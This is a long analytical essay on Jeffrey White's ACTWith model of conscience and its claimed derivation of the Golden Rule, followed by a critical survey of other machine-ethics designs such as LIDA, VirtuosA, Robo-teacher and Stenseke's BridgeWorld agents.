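White's chapter contains no equations, so the numbers and arithmetic in this example are mine. Suppose living in the passer-by's situation takes 3 units of energy a day, and the felt difference is the energy needed to live in the sick man's situation minus the energy needed to live in the passer-by's.

If the passer-by closes at once, the sick man's situation never enters the comparison, and the felt difference is 0. If he opens his feelings (o/c), he has to use his own experience to estimate how bad the man's situation is. He might remember waiting two hours for a bus in the snow and guess 9, so the felt difference is 9 − 3 = 6. If he then asks questions (o/o), he learns that the man has a fever and has been outside for weeks. He corrects his estimate to 18, and the felt difference rises to 18 − 3 = 15. In c/o he accepts the figure of 18, and in c/c he can act on the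 difference of 15.

The example shows why the model needs both levels. With sympathy but no inquiry, the passer-by feels a difference of 6 when it should be 15. Someone who had never been cold or ill might put the cost at 3 and feel no difference, however open his feelings were.

It also reveals a difficulty with White's claim that conscience moves us towards situations with the least strain between our own situation and those of others. An agent designed only to reduce the difference it feels would do best to stop feeling it. Suppose the passer-by could give the sick man a coat that would bring his cost down from 18 to 10. Even ignoring what the coat costs the giver, a felt difference of 7 would remain. By turning away and thinking about Disney World, the passer-by can bring that difference down to 0 immediately and at no cost.

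White says that closed agents tend to get ahead in a society that rewards selfishness, while open agents carry a growing burden. He presents this as a criticism of society, but it is also a problem for the design. An agent that keeps closing does learn less about the world and other people, as White could reply, but Scrooge still understood enough to become rich. A designer would have to make the machine try to reduce the actual difference even when it doesn't feel it, and the model includes no rule for that.

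### Adam Smith in ACTWith notation

White tests the model against a passage from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which describes how we come to feel for a man in torment. White admires the passage because, on Smith's account, our feelings come from first imagining ourselves in the man's situation, rather than simply from catching his feelings.

White labels the phrases of the passage with the modes of the cycle and finds that they complete it twice. The first time, we place ourselves in the man's situation (o/c), conceive ourselves enduring his torments (o/o), enter his body, as it were (c/o), and become to some extent the same person (c/c). The second time, we form an idea of his sensations (o/c), feel a weaker version of them (o/o), bring his agonies home to ourselves (c/o) and make them our own (c/c). We tremble at the thought of what he feels only after the second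 cycle.

In *Models of Moral Cognition*, White labels the same passage differently. Entering the man's body and becoming the same person as him are now both o/o. Forming an idea of his sensations and feeling a weaker version of them are both c/o. Becoming the same person is therefore c/c in one text and o/o in the other, although these are opposite modes. If White himself can label the same words so differently, the definitions of the modes must be fairly loose.

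White also applies the labels to two modern theories. The philosopher Paul Thagard recommends that we make decisions by setting out the problem, reflecting on our goals, checking our beliefs about how to achieve them, and then making an intuitive judgment. White matches these steps to the four modes in order. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that moral judgments come to us as quick intuitions and that we usually look for reasons afterwards. White says that Haidt's theory goes from o/c to c/o and skips o/o, the step in which we would form a new understanding.

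White concludes that ACTWith is more fundamental than either theory, but the fit is weak evidence for this. If a theory can skip, repeat or combine steps and still count as a match, then almost any account of how people feel, think and act will match. White's criticism of Haidt is more valuable because psychologists could test it. If White is right, people who find out more about someone's situation before judging should sometimes change their minds, rather than just find better reasons for their first reaction.

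### What a programmer would still need

White based the model on CLARION, a computer model of human learning by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun. CLARION's lower level learns skills and associations through experience, and its upper level holds explicit rules, some of which the system extracts from what the lower level has learned. White kept both levels and the idea of extracting rules from experience. He expects that an agent that had met many people like the man on the grate would arrive at something like the golden rule.

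However, White made the lower level of ACTWith the level of feeling, whereas in CLARION it holds know-how that is hard to put into words. He also left out the machinery that makes CLARION a working program, and deliberately did not tie ACTWith to any particular task or technology. He doesn't specify the systems in which mirroring and disgust would operate, but suggests that designers might model them on human or other primate brains or take them from artificial intelligence.

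A programmer would therefore know the order of the four modes but would have to work out almost everything else. He would have to decide how the machine should represent a situation and how it should estimate what a stranger's life is like from his face and a few words. He would also have to decide how many times it should go round the cycle before it acts, and what it should do if fifty people need help at once. Even when it reaches c/c, the machine can't determine from a felt difference of 15 whether to offer money or call an ambulance.

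White acknowledges some of these gaps in his notes. He says a realistic version would need two measures of tension, one for the agent and one for the world, and he calls his account of weighing costs against benefits "an overt simplification". He thinks the comparisons could be formalised, perhaps as surfaces laid over one another, but he doesn't do it in the chapter.

White refers readers to his unpublished book *Conscience* (2009), which develops the model's basic architecture and uses the model to interpret Socrates, Kant, Heidegger and Martin Luther King. His CV still lists the book as a draft under revision.

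There appears to be no implementation of ACTWith. None of the publications and talks on White's CV has a title that suggests one, and his recent work on the model, including a 2023 talk on empathy training and a 2024 article on ethics education, is about teaching people. Teaching people was always one of the model's two purposes, and it is the easier one to achieve. People can already imagine another person's situation and ask questions about it, so a reminder to do these things in order may help them. Someone would first have to build those abilities into a machine.

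### The robots of Jun Tani

White has come closest to working machines through his collaboration with the roboticist Jun Tani. According to White's CV, he worked in cognitive robotics at KAIST, a university in South Korea, in 2015 and 2016, and has been with the cognitive neurorobotics group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology since 2017. The two have written a series of papers on what we can learn about consciousness from robots. The third, *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches* (White and Tani, 2017), concentrates on the self.

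The experiments themselves are the subject of a review by Tani and White (2020), in *Cognitive neurorobotics and self in the shared world*. Tani's robots constantly predict what they will sense next and learn from their errors. The review explains this through the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A robot receives sensations X and makes a guess, q(z), about their hidden cause z. It tries to keep the following quantity low:

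F = −E[ln p(X|z)] + D[q(z) ‖ p(z)]

The first term is large when the robot's guess makes its actual sensations improbable. The second is large when the guess is far from p(z), what the robot expected beforehand. The robot can reduce its errors by changing its guess, which is perception, or by acting so that its sensations better match its predictions. Tani and White illustrate this with a winged snowflake that will melt if it leaves the cold air, so it tries to anticipate the next gust and flaps its wings to stay where it is.

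One of Tani's networks contains a small set of adjustable values that represent its current estimate. As the robot moves, the network repeatedly revises these values to better account for the last few moments, then uses them to predict what comes next.

The resemblance to ACTWith is clear. Both start from the idea that an organism has to preserve itself in a changing world, and in both a mismatch leads the agent to revise its understanding or act. In a note on the man on the grate, White himself describes further passes of the cycle as generating error signals and feeding them back.

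But Tani's robots do not implement ACTWith, because the two kinds of mismatch are different. A prediction error is the gap between what a robot expected to sense and what it sensed, and it has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. A robot that predicted every shiver of the man on the grate would have no error to correct, and so no reason to help him.

The research could still help someone build one. An agent that compares its own situation with another's must be able to tell the two apart. Tani and White describe experiments by Verena Hafner and colleagues that suggest how a robot might begin to do this. The robots predicted some of the sensations caused by their own movements and cancelled them out, but they couldn't predict the sensations caused by others' movements, so those remained.

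Tani and White also say that hybrid models such as Sun's may face the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting a machine's symbols to the things they are supposed to stand for. The upper level works with separate symbols and the lower level with continuous patterns of sensation and movement, so the two lack a common scale on which they can closely interact. ACTWith would inherit this problem if a programmer built it on CLARION, because what the agent feels has to correct what it understands on every pass of the cycle. Tani's networks may avoid the problem, since a single network learns from the robot's sensations and movements and develops its higher and lower levels together. These networks may therefore be a better basis for ACTWith than the architecture White started from.

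## Does a moral law follow from that mechanism?

White predicts that an agent that runs the ACTWith cycle for long enough will arrive at a form of the Golden Rule. In his version, an agent must never "put another into a situation that you would not seek for your own". The agent would extract this rule from experience, so nobody would program it in. White would therefore have engineers start with the architecture rather than a moral theory.

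### From comfort to the Golden Rule

White doesn't set out the derivation in numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent will have to live in whatever situation it brings about, so it seeks situations where it can meet its needs cheaply and avoids those where it can't.
2. It judges a situation by taking it up as if it were its own, and it can do this with another agent's situation too.
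3. All agents need energy and obey the same laws of nature, so the cost of living in a situation is a measure they share.
4. When the agent takes up the situation of the sick man on the grate, it finds that nobody would seek to be there.
5. It has many such encounters, and the rule-learning part of its architecture generalises from them.
6. The result is the Golden Rule, though probably not in those words.

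The last step is weak. A learner might well conclude from a hundred encounters like the one at the grate that living outdoors in winter is harmful and that it should keep its own home. The passer-by did not put the man on the grate, so the scene contains no example of what the rule forbids. The agent would need a different kind of experience, such as evicting a tenant and then feeling what the tenant's life on the street is like. White says that people who consider how their everyday actions affect others may change their way of life, so he could add such cases. But the agent would still have to treat the tenant's hardship as a reason not to evict, and not merely as a fact about tenants.

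The rule also doesn't cover the passer-by who ignores the sick man, since he didn't put the man in his circumstances. White has two companion rules that cover both acting and failing to act: don't become an object of your own disgust, and do become an object of reverence. These rules come from comparing selves rather than circumstances. White notes that even a poor man can be worthy of reverence, so the passer-by might learn from the man on the grate how to bear hardship, as well as how bad it is.

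The three rules can conflict. In a footnote to *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality*, White warned that following the Golden Rule might lead an agent to break one of the others. He gave no example, but someone who wanted to spend his life drunk could keep his friends drunk without breaking the Golden Rule, and still come to despise himself for doing so. The 2013 chapter repeats the rules without the warning and doesn't specify which takes priority.

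### Mill on conscience

White supports the derivation with readings of Mill and Kant. The third chapter of Mill's *Utilitarianism* concerns the "ultimate sanction" of the principle of utility. White takes this to mean that conscience is the final judge of every moral action, so a calculation of consequences would have to satisfy conscience before the act counted as right.

Mill used "sanction" to mean whatever moves people to obey a principle or makes them feel bound by it, but his standard of right was utility. He also thought upbringing could direct conscience towards almost anything, including the absurd or harmful. Conscience can therefore move people to do what they believe is right without showing that their belief is correct.

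White finds Mill more useful for explaining why people care about each other. Mill says we naturally want our feelings and aims to harmonize with those of our fellow creatures, and that education can strengthen this desire until a person wouldn't wish for any benefit that others didn't share. White describes this as compassion growing out of the wish for one's own happiness.

An agent with this want would have a motive to obey the Golden Rule. But a machine that seeks only to meet its own needs efficiently won't have the want unless someone adds it. Mill himself says that in most people the feeling is much weaker than their selfish feelings, and that some people lack it altogether.

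### Kant on feeling and reason

White also reads Kant as a philosopher of feeling. In the Victorian translation White uses, a good will is one whose maxim (the principle it acts on) would not be "repugnant to itself" if everyone followed it. White takes repugnance to mean disgust, so the contradiction Kant warns against becomes a feeling of self-disgust. On this reading, reverence is the feeling that draws us to imitate an admirable person, real or ideal. Conscience is the "spring" that moves us, and our sole moral duty is to cultivate it.

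On the common reading, Kant starts from reason. The moral law binds every rational being regardless of what it feels, and we find out what the law requires by asking whether we could will our maxim as a law for everyone. White quotes a standard version from the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who objects to building Kantian machines. In Tonkens's version, moral actions conform to the categorical imperative, are done out of duty, and are performed by rational and free beings. *Kantian ethics in the age of Artificial Intelligence and robotics* similarly lists the categorical imperative, autonomy of the will, rational capacity and human dignity as core elements.

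The common reading also includes feeling, but places it after the law. In a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that respect (White's "reverence") is the effect of the law on us and not its cause. He adds that respect for a person is respect for the law that the person exemplifies. White quotes the footnote's last sentence, which says that moral interest rests solely on respect, as further proof that Kant's ethics is grounded in feeling. But the rest of the footnote supports the common reading.

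White's other quotations have similar problems:

- **Repugnance.** Kant's German verb is *widerstreiten*, to conflict. The translator was using "repugnant" in its older sense of "inconsistent", which has nothing to do with disgust.
- **The spring.** Kant says we should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' cells to escape painful sympathy, because this emotion is a spring that nature gave us. The spring in that sentence is sympathy, not conscience.
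- **The sole duty.** Kant writes that "the only duty there is here room for, is to cultivate one's conscience". "Here" means with regard to conscience, which he thinks we all have already and so can't have a duty to acquire. White himself quotes another duty from the same work, to take an active part in the lot of others.

White also says that Kant distilled the moral law from experience, as the machine is supposed to do. But Kant says in the preface to the *Groundwork* that we must look for the basis of obligation in reason alone, not in human nature or in our circumstances.

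White is right that many summaries of Kant leave out too much. Kant held that a being must already have moral feeling, conscience, love of others and self-respect to be receptive to duty at all, and that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead. So a designer who follows Kant may need to give the machine something like feeling, though the machine would need it to respond to the moral law, not to discover what the law is.

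White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, comes closer to the common reading. Kant's moral agent resembles a good king or queen who makes laws for an ideal community, the "kingdom of ends", and lives under them as its lowliest subject. This agent acts on conceptions of law rather than on its animal nature. White quotes the Kant scholar Allen Wood, who says that humanity's vocation is to refashion itself by "opposing its natural-social impulses" towards competition and discord. It is hard to see how a law that opposes our natural impulses could simply come from one of them, the impulse towards comfort.

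### Comfort and obligation

David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin to say how they ought to be. White's derivation seems to do this. Each of us has a reason to stay out of the sick man's situation, because nobody would seek it, but we can't infer from this that we ought to keep other people out of it.

In *Models of Moral Cognition*, White objects to psychologists who base morality on evolved emotions, because an account of how we feel "does not tell us what should be done". The same objection applies to basing morality on our tendency to seek comfort, which also evolved.

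He answers that reason supplies ideals. With these we can put up with a bad feeling now for the sake of something better, and judge our feelings by where they lead. The ideal is the state of least strain between one's own situation and other people's, and he identifies this state with Kant's highest good.

But this ideal doesn't come from the search for comfort, and as stated it isn't a very good one. The difference between the passer-by's situation and the sick man's disappears if the sick man gets his health and a home back, but also if the passer-by loses his. White can reply that both men want less burdensome lives, which favours the first outcome. But then how well each man lives matters, rather than the difference between them, and White still has to explain why either man should care about both lives.

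It may be better to read the derivation as a prediction about what the agent will come to believe. White says that if the Golden Rule emerges from the model's normal operation, this demonstrates that the model is adequate. He is then assuming the rule is correct and using it to test the model. Hume's complaint doesn't apply to this claim, but on this reading the model no longer explains why the rule binds anyone.

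### Why open when closing pays?

Even the prediction requires the agent to keep opening to others. White grants that closed agents tend to do better in a society that rewards selfishness, but he offers several reasons to open anyway.

Agents have to live in the world their actions create. A landlord who evicts people every winter may end up living in a more dangerous city. This gives him some reason to care what happens to his tenants, but he can also move to the suburbs, and some of the harm will come only after his death.

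White also says that open agents learn faster and communicate better, because they gain experience from other people's lives as well as their own. That is probably true, but a swindler also benefits from understanding what his victims hope for and fear. To exclude the swindler, White would have to say that real openness includes taking on the other person's needs, and would then need to explain why the swindler should be open in that sense.

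The best reply draws on the companion rules. Someone who closes himself to others gives up the chance to become a person worth revering, and if he has any ideal of himself, his conscience will trouble him. This would move someone who already admires kindness, but not Scrooge if his ideal was just a richer version of himself.

Kant avoids this difficulty. He can tell us to seek out the poor because he thinks we already have a duty to help them and that sympathy makes us more likely to do it. In White's theory the duty is supposed to emerge from the visits, so it can't be the reason for making them. If a designer builds the machine to open to everyone, its concern for others comes from the designer and not from the search for comfort.

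### Tastes that differ

White points out that some fish keep to warm water and others to cold. Suppose a cold-water fish followed his Golden Rule literally. It would never put another fish in warm water, even one that needed it, and would see nothing wrong with moving a warm-water fish somewhere cold. A machine that ran best in a dark room at five degrees could make the same mistake with people.

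White has a good answer to this. A situation in his sense includes the agent as well as its surroundings, so the cold-water fish should imagine being a warm-water fish in cold water.

However, the rule now requires the agent not to put others where it would not want to be if it were them, and people sometimes want things they should not get. Kant raised this problem himself. White says that the categorical imperative formalises the Golden Rule, but in another footnote to the *Groundwork* Kant denies that the familiar rule against doing to others what you don't want done to yourself could serve as a principle. One of his reasons is that a criminal could use it to argue with the judge who sentences him, since no judge would want to be in prison.

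Kant also complained that the Golden Rule contains no duties to oneself. White's rule about self-disgust deals with that. White could also say that the judge should take up the situations of the criminal's past and future victims as well. That seems right, but the judge must then decide whose situation counts for more, and the Golden Rule provides no way to do that.

### Who sets the example?

White's agent starts by imitating exemplars, people whose conduct shows what a good life looks like. The difference between itself and an exemplar creates a tension that moves the agent to become more like the exemplar. Without suitable exemplars, White says, doing the right thing is "a crap shoot", and the agent would need an impossible amount of computation to picture the moral self it should become.

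This is a large concession, because the law may then come from the exemplars rather than from the cycle. An agent brought up among kind people might learn the Golden Rule from them, as children do. White accepts that we will be the first exemplars for machines, and concludes that we can't expect them to act morally if we don't.

The agent also has to recognise a good exemplar. Kant thought that we could never derive morality from examples, because we have to use moral principles to judge whether an example is good. White says that exemplars are only a starting point, and that the agent imitates them where this might lead to a lower-energy state, "metaphysically" as well as physically. If he means ordinary comfort, a comfortable miser like Scrooge is a better model than Socrates. If the metaphysical part includes moral worth, the agent needs to know what moral worth is before it can choose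 an exemplar.

White's own evidence makes the first option unattractive. He argues that people don't pursue goodness merely for its rewards, since many of the exemplars they remember met tragic ends and still inspire others around the world. This is a fair point against cynicism, but it suggests that people's reverence for someone doesn't depend on how comfortable that person's life was.

Haidt thinks adults teach virtue by placing children in situations that trigger the right intuitions. White also asks where the hero who breaks the cycle comes from if each generation passes on what feels right to it. This is a good question, and it applies to imitation too. White would answer that an exemplar can be ideal as well as real, so an agent can imagine someone better than anyone it has met. But the agent would still need some way to tell that the imagined person was better.

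White's recent work on exemplars concerns human students and does not test whether the cycle produces the Golden Rule. *Augmenting Morality through Ethics Education* recommends whistleblowers as exemplars, and cites research by Han and Dawson in which people reported more moral elevation when an exemplar seemed relatable and attainable. It also cites Kotluk and Tormey's warning that overly tragic cases can make students distance themselves. In ACTWith terms, a student who sees too many men on grates may learn to close. The warning is useful to teachers, and a designer who planned to train a machine on such scenes would have to check for the same effect.

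### What an experiment would have to show

White says there is only one way to test his claim: "we must build it". The experiment would need an agent that hadn't already been given the answer. The Golden Rule appears many times in human writing, so a program trained on that writing could recite the rule, but this wouldn't be evidence for his claim. The designers also couldn't reward the agent for making others comfortable, because that would build in the concern that is supposed to emerge.

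They might place the agent in a simulated town where it could save energy by leaving others worse off, for example by taking the last of the fuel. Some of the others would need warmth and some cold, and they could retaliate only some of the time, because in other cases they would never find out who had done it. White would predict that the agent learns to leave the fuel even when nobody could retaliate, and to show the same restraint in situations unlike those it trained on and towards agents whose needs differ from its own.

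White expects the agent's rule to be worded differently from ours, so the researchers would have to identify it by what it does. If they deleted it from the upper level, the agent's conduct in new situations should get worse. They should also run versions of the agent that lack one of the open stages. If those versions behave just as well, the cycle did not produce the rule.

The exemplars would need the most care. If agents raised among kind exemplars turned out kind and agents raised among selfish ones turned out selfish, imitation would explain both results. A better test would give each agent equal numbers of kind and selfish exemplars, and let the selfish ones live more comfortably. For White's theory to hold, the agent would still have to choose the kind ones.

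## What have other designers built from theories of moral agency?

Nobody appears to have built ACTWith, but other designers have started from other theories, and some have running programs. To judge how much a machine depends on its theory, we can ask whether the designers could replace that theory with a rival without changing the code. If they could, the machine doesn't depend on the theory, though the theory may have inspired the designers or supplied some of the numbers they entered.

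### Utilitarian and Kantian machines

In their 2000 paper, Allen, Varner and Zinser asked what it would take to compute the best-known moral theories. For utilitarianism, the obstacle is the endless calculation that Allen calls a "computational black hole". A machine with ten options at each step that looks twenty steps ahead must compare 10^20 sequences, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion sequences a second. There would still be no moral reason to stop at the twentieth step.

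Programmers usually handle an endless future by discounting it. They pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply the value of anything that happens t steps from now by γ^t. With γ at 0.95, an event a hundred steps away counts for about 0.6 per cent of what it would today, so the machine can safely ignore the distant future. This makes the calculation manageable, but it departs from strict utilitarianism, in which a pain matters just as much whenever it occurs.

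A machine that follows rules avoids the regress if it only has to check each act against a list, but the rules can conflict. Asimov's first law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If a robot can stop a gunman only by injuring him, the law forbids both injuring him and standing by. Ranking the laws doesn't help, because the conflict is within a single law. Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen instead programmed a version of W. D. Ross's ethics, in which one duty can outweigh another. Wallach, Franklin and Allen cite this work among several experimental systems in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, but call them all rudimentary.

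Kant's theory seems promising for machine ethics because it has a single test for every maxim, or rule of action. In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers considered how a machine might run this test. The machine would state its maxim, rewrite it as a law that everyone follows, and look for a contradiction. In Kant's example, someone borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The law "everyone who needs money makes a false promise" leads to a contradiction only if we add that lenders would stop believing such promises, so that nobody could borrow money this way. Powers therefore also considered giving the machine common-sense background knowledge and having it check each new maxim against the ones it had already accepted.

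Powers's machine, which remained a proposal, faces another difficulty. If the maxims and background facts are written in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a program can eventually find any contradiction that exists, but no program can confirm in every case that there isn't one. The machine might therefore search forever before permitting an innocent action.

Wallach and colleagues think that every attempt to program a moral theory from the top down runs into some version of the frame problem. The machine needs a great deal of information about human psychology and the effects of actions, and it has trouble telling when it has enough. This affects Kantian machines too, since evaluating a false promise to repay a loan requires predicting how lenders will behave.

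Still, the theory would affect how these machines are designed. A utilitarian machine needs a way to forecast and add up outcomes, while a Kantian one needs a way to find contradictions, so a programmer couldn't turn one into the other by changing a few numbers.

A theory can also shape the code of a machine with a narrow job. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes a design for automated vehicles by Sarah Thornton and colleagues. The design optimizes for the vehicle's goals, as a consequentialist would, and treats traffic rules as constraints, as a deontologist would. The vehicle's social role determines how much weight each gets, so an ambulance with a dying passenger may run a red light. Stenseke correctly objects that the design leaves out character and learning, but a designer of ambulances may not need them.

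### LIDA: a moral choice in a third of a second

The computer scientist Stan Franklin and his team developed LIDA, a general model of human thought. It is based on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that many unconscious processes compete for attention and that the winner's content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to the others. Wallach and Allen joined Franklin to work out how such a system could make moral decisions.

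Their example is an employee who has learned to use Photoshop at work and is tempted to copy it onto a home computer. The idea "let's copy it" has just come to mind. The next cycle then goes like this:

1. The agent senses its surroundings and its own internal state. Its perceptual memory recognises objects, situations and feelings, and each feeling has a positive or negative value.
2. A workspace combines these with what remains from earlier cycles, including the proposal to copy the program.
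3. The proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory, because the agent has previously associated copying with stealing.
4. Small programs called attention codelets each look for one kind of content. One of them, an objector, joins the proposal and the rule into "don't copy it; that would be stealing".
5. This objection competes with whatever else is going on, such as a noise in the street. If it wins, the system broadcasts it, and the agent is conscious of it in the functional sense.
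6. The broadcast activates stored templates for actions that suit the situation, and the agent selects one. In this case the action is internal: it stops a timer.

A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds. Cycles overlap, so a person would go through five to ten of them a second.

LIDA uses a timer to end deliberation. The timer starts when a proposal comes to mind, and if it runs out before an objection arises, the agent normally acts on the proposal. An objection stops and resets the timer, and a supporting thought starts it again. To keep deliberation from going on indefinitely, LIDA shortens the timer slightly at each restart, and each proposal or objection loses strength whenever it becomes conscious.

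If the agent often applies the rule to software, it may learn a more specific one, "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", and link it to bad feelings. After enough repetition, this rule stops the temptation from becoming a proposal. LIDA describes how a principle the agent once had to think about could become a habit.

But the contest compares only the strength of the desire and the objection, not whether the objection is a good one. Suppose the desire for Photoshop starts at 10, the objection starts at 6, and each loses 2 whenever it comes to mind. After three appearances each, the objection is at 0 and the desire is still at 4. This is a believable account of how people talk themselves into things, but a designer who wanted an honest machine would have to make sure that honest considerations started out strong enough.

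Wallach and colleagues themselves call LIDA "morally neutral" and say that an agent built on it might act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs. They aim to show how feelings, rules and virtues could all influence a decision, rather than to implement any one ethical theory. LIDA relies heavily on global workspace theory, but that is a theory of consciousness. LIDA's morality is in its data, and its cycle would run just as well if a programmer replaced the rule against stealing with "never pay for software".

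When Wallach and colleagues published the model in 2010, its moral part was only a design. An earlier program, IDA, had found new postings for sailors in the US Navy, and parts of LIDA were running. But LIDA had no theory of mind, so it could not represent what other people believe or want, and the process by which it would reconsider its own rules was only outlined. In their later paper on consciousness, they imagine thousands of codelets searching each situation for morally relevant features, though someone would still have to decide what those features were.

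### VirtuosA: a robot that learns to stop mugging

Virtue ethics seems to suit machines that learn, because it treats goodness as something an agent acquires through practice. Crook and Corneli (2021) add in *The Anatomy of moral agency* that character affects which options an agent considers at all. For example, few people who go into a bank for cash think about robbing it.

Crook and Corneli based their model, VirtuosA, on the Christian philosopher Dallas Willard's division of the self into will, thought, feeling, body, social context, and a soul that holds the rest together. They match these to areas of the brain and then to parts of a program. Seven components put goals and actions into a shared working memory. Two of them produce habits of thought and action, and the others handle reasoning, long-term reward, immediate emotion, attachment to others, and executive control.

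Each component has a weight, which determines how strongly its suggestions compete for attention. A robot has a weak will if its executive control has a low weight. A suggestion fades unless some component keeps attention on it. A component's weight rises if its suggestions often lead to action, so a robot that keeps giving in to its emotions will find them harder to resist.

Crook and Corneli illustrate this with a building site on a nine-by-nine grid. Two robots, R1 and R2, earn rewards by carrying supplies from a collection point to separate delivery points. While trying out new actions, R1 discovers that it can collect a reward sooner by bumping into R2 to disable it and taking its load. This also removes a competitor for supplies, and R1 begins to rob R2 habitually.

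Then a mentor robot returns to the site. R1 is attached to the mentor because staying nearby has benefited R1 before. R1 watches the mentor repair R2 and give it supplies, and imagines doing the same. After enough repetitions, R1 helps R2 instead of mugging it.

Crook and Corneli describe what the program would do but report no run of it. They suggest a suitable technique for each component but assume the results that matter most. These include the mentor's example outweighing the extra reward from mugging, and a robot that had learned to repair R2 going on to be kind in other situations.

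The kindness also comes from outside the theory. If the mentor had been a thief, R1 could have learned theft from it in the same way. Executive control might have prevented this, but it applies values that the designers supply. VirtuosA has the same problem with exemplars as ACTWith.

Crook and Corneli regard this flexibility as an advantage. They say their model could accommodate all the main types of ethical theory if designers emphasised different components, such as reasoning for theories based on rules or reward for theories based on consequences. They also use it to redescribe generous tit-for-tat, a simple strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The strategy starts by cooperating, returns cooperation, and forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b,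 where c is a cost and b a benefit. If c is 1 and b is 4, it forgives three out of four defections on average. If a program this short counts as an example of the architecture, the architecture excludes very little.

### Learning from exemplars

Another way to make a machine virtuous is to have it copy good people directly. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory for this is called exemplarism. She argues that we can talk about virtue before we define it, by pointing to people we admire and saying that good people are like them. In the same way, people could point to water long before they knew its chemistry.

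Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues put part of this theory into formal logic in 2019. In their model, as Stenseke explains it, a robot approves of someone's action if it leads to a result that the robot desires. If the robot repeatedly approves of what a person does, it treats that person as an exemplar and generalises from their actions. The robot's existing desires therefore determine whom it admires, so R1, which wanted supplies, would have admired a successful mugger.

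Mabaso (2020), in *Robots are not ethical like people*, gets closer to a working machine by imagining a robot mathematics teacher called Robo-teacher. One pupil keeps disrupting the class, and the robot gives her so much attention that the other pupils get too little. Mabaso suggests that designers could ask exemplary teachers what they would do and turn their answers into a model of the classroom.

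The model gives the pupil five possible states (disruptive, angry, unclear, quiet and happy) and the robot three possible actions (reprimand, observe and encourage). The robot gets −1 when the pupil is disruptive or angry, 0 when her state is unclear, 1 when she is quiet and 5 when she is happy. For each state and action, the model specifies the probability of each possible next state. For example, if the robot reprimands a disruptive pupil, she stays disruptive with probability 0.4 and becomes unclear, quiet or angry with probability 0.2 each.

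The robot's sensors are unreliable, so it has to work out how likely each state is. Suppose it reprimands a disruptive pupil and its sensors then indicate that she is angry. In Mabaso's model, they give this reading half the time when she really is angry, but also a quarter of the time when she is disruptive or her state is unclear. The robot multiplies each probability by the chance of getting that reading:

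- disruptive: 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10
- unclear: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05
- angry: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

It then divides each result by the total, 0.25. The pupil is now disruptive with probability 0.4, angry with 0.4 and unclear with 0.2. So the robot shouldn't treat its sensor readings as certain.

Mabaso gave the problem to an existing solver, which found the best policy in about 19 seconds on a 2014 laptop. The policy generally switches between reprimanding and observing while the pupil is angry or disruptive, and encourages her once she is quiet. Mabaso used assumed numbers because the work didn't include collecting data from exemplary teachers.

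The designer can use exemplarism to decide whose advice to ask for, but the solver would run just as well on numbers from a bad teacher. The model also leaves out the original moral problem, which was that Robo-teacher was treating the other pupils unfairly. Because those pupils aren't in the model, Robo-teacher could spend the entire lesson encouraging Nancy and still get an excellent score.

Choosing the exemplars is also difficult. Robo-teacher can't admire anyone, so Mabaso assumes that it has a database with a score for each teacher. Whoever assigned the scores has already decided what good teaching is. Critics of Zagzebski make a similar point about humans. Szutta, like Kant, thinks we need some idea of what is good before we can choose exemplars. Kotsonis argues that admiration depends on culture, since many ordinary Germans under the Nazis admired the people the party told them to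 admire. Zagzebski replies that people can educate their admiration and change their exemplars over time. That reply is reasonable for people, but a machine with a fixed list of scores can't change its exemplars. Mabaso concludes that exemplarist machines would be suitable only for well-defined tasks in societies that no single ideology dominates.

### Stenseke's islanders

Jakob Stenseke's work goes further than these designs because his agents learn. In *Artificial virtuous agents* (2021), he set out to take virtue ethics from theory to machine implementation. In his 2022 paper, he put the agents into a simulation, which he describes as the first technical implementation of artificial virtuous agents.

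The agents live in BridgeWorld, a group of five islands. Their home is the central one, and food grows on only one of the other four at any time. Each day, every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, comes back and eats. An agent starves if its reserves are too low. It may also fall into the water on the way, and then it survives only if another agent crossing the same bridge rescues it. The rescuer may drown too.

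The agents face three moral choices. If another agent asks where the food is, they can tell the truth or lie. If one calls from the water, they can attempt a rescue or keep walking. If one begs for food, they can share or refuse. Helping never benefits the helper at the time, but every agent will probably need help eventually. If all the agents are selfish, more of them die than necessary. Complete selflessness is dangerous too, because agents drown in hopeless rescues or give away the food they need themselves.

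Each agent has three virtues: courage, generosity and honesty. Stenseke follows Aristotle and treats a virtue as a mean between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Each virtue therefore has a value between −1 (too little) and +1 (too much). When the agent receives information about a situation, the value of the relevant virtue determines how it acts.

To learn, an agent needs a goal, and Stenseke calls this its conception of *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for flourishing. For example, an agent's goal might be to receive more praise and less blame from others. After each action, the agent checks whether it has come closer to its goal. If it has, the program strengthens the virtue that produced the action, and if not, it weakens it. In mathematical terms, the agent looks for the policy π (a rule that picks an action for each state) that maximises

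E[Σ γ^t Φ(s_t, a_t)]

Here Φ is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, γ is the discount, and E is the expected value. An agent can also learn from exemplars. It may take another agent as an exemplar if they share a goal and the other agent has been more successful at achieving it.

Stenseke reports that the agents learned to tackle the cooperation problems, and that they displayed character, virtues, learning from experience and the pursuit of eudaimonia. The cooperation is more informative than the other results, because Stenseke programmed in the virtues, the learning rule and the goal.

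Virtue ethics does contribute something to the design here. An agent's generosity, for example, affects both whether it shares its food and whether it asks others for directions, because a very selfless agent won't ask. If experience changes its generosity, its behaviour changes in both situations. This is roughly what we mean by character, and separate rules for each situation wouldn't have this effect.

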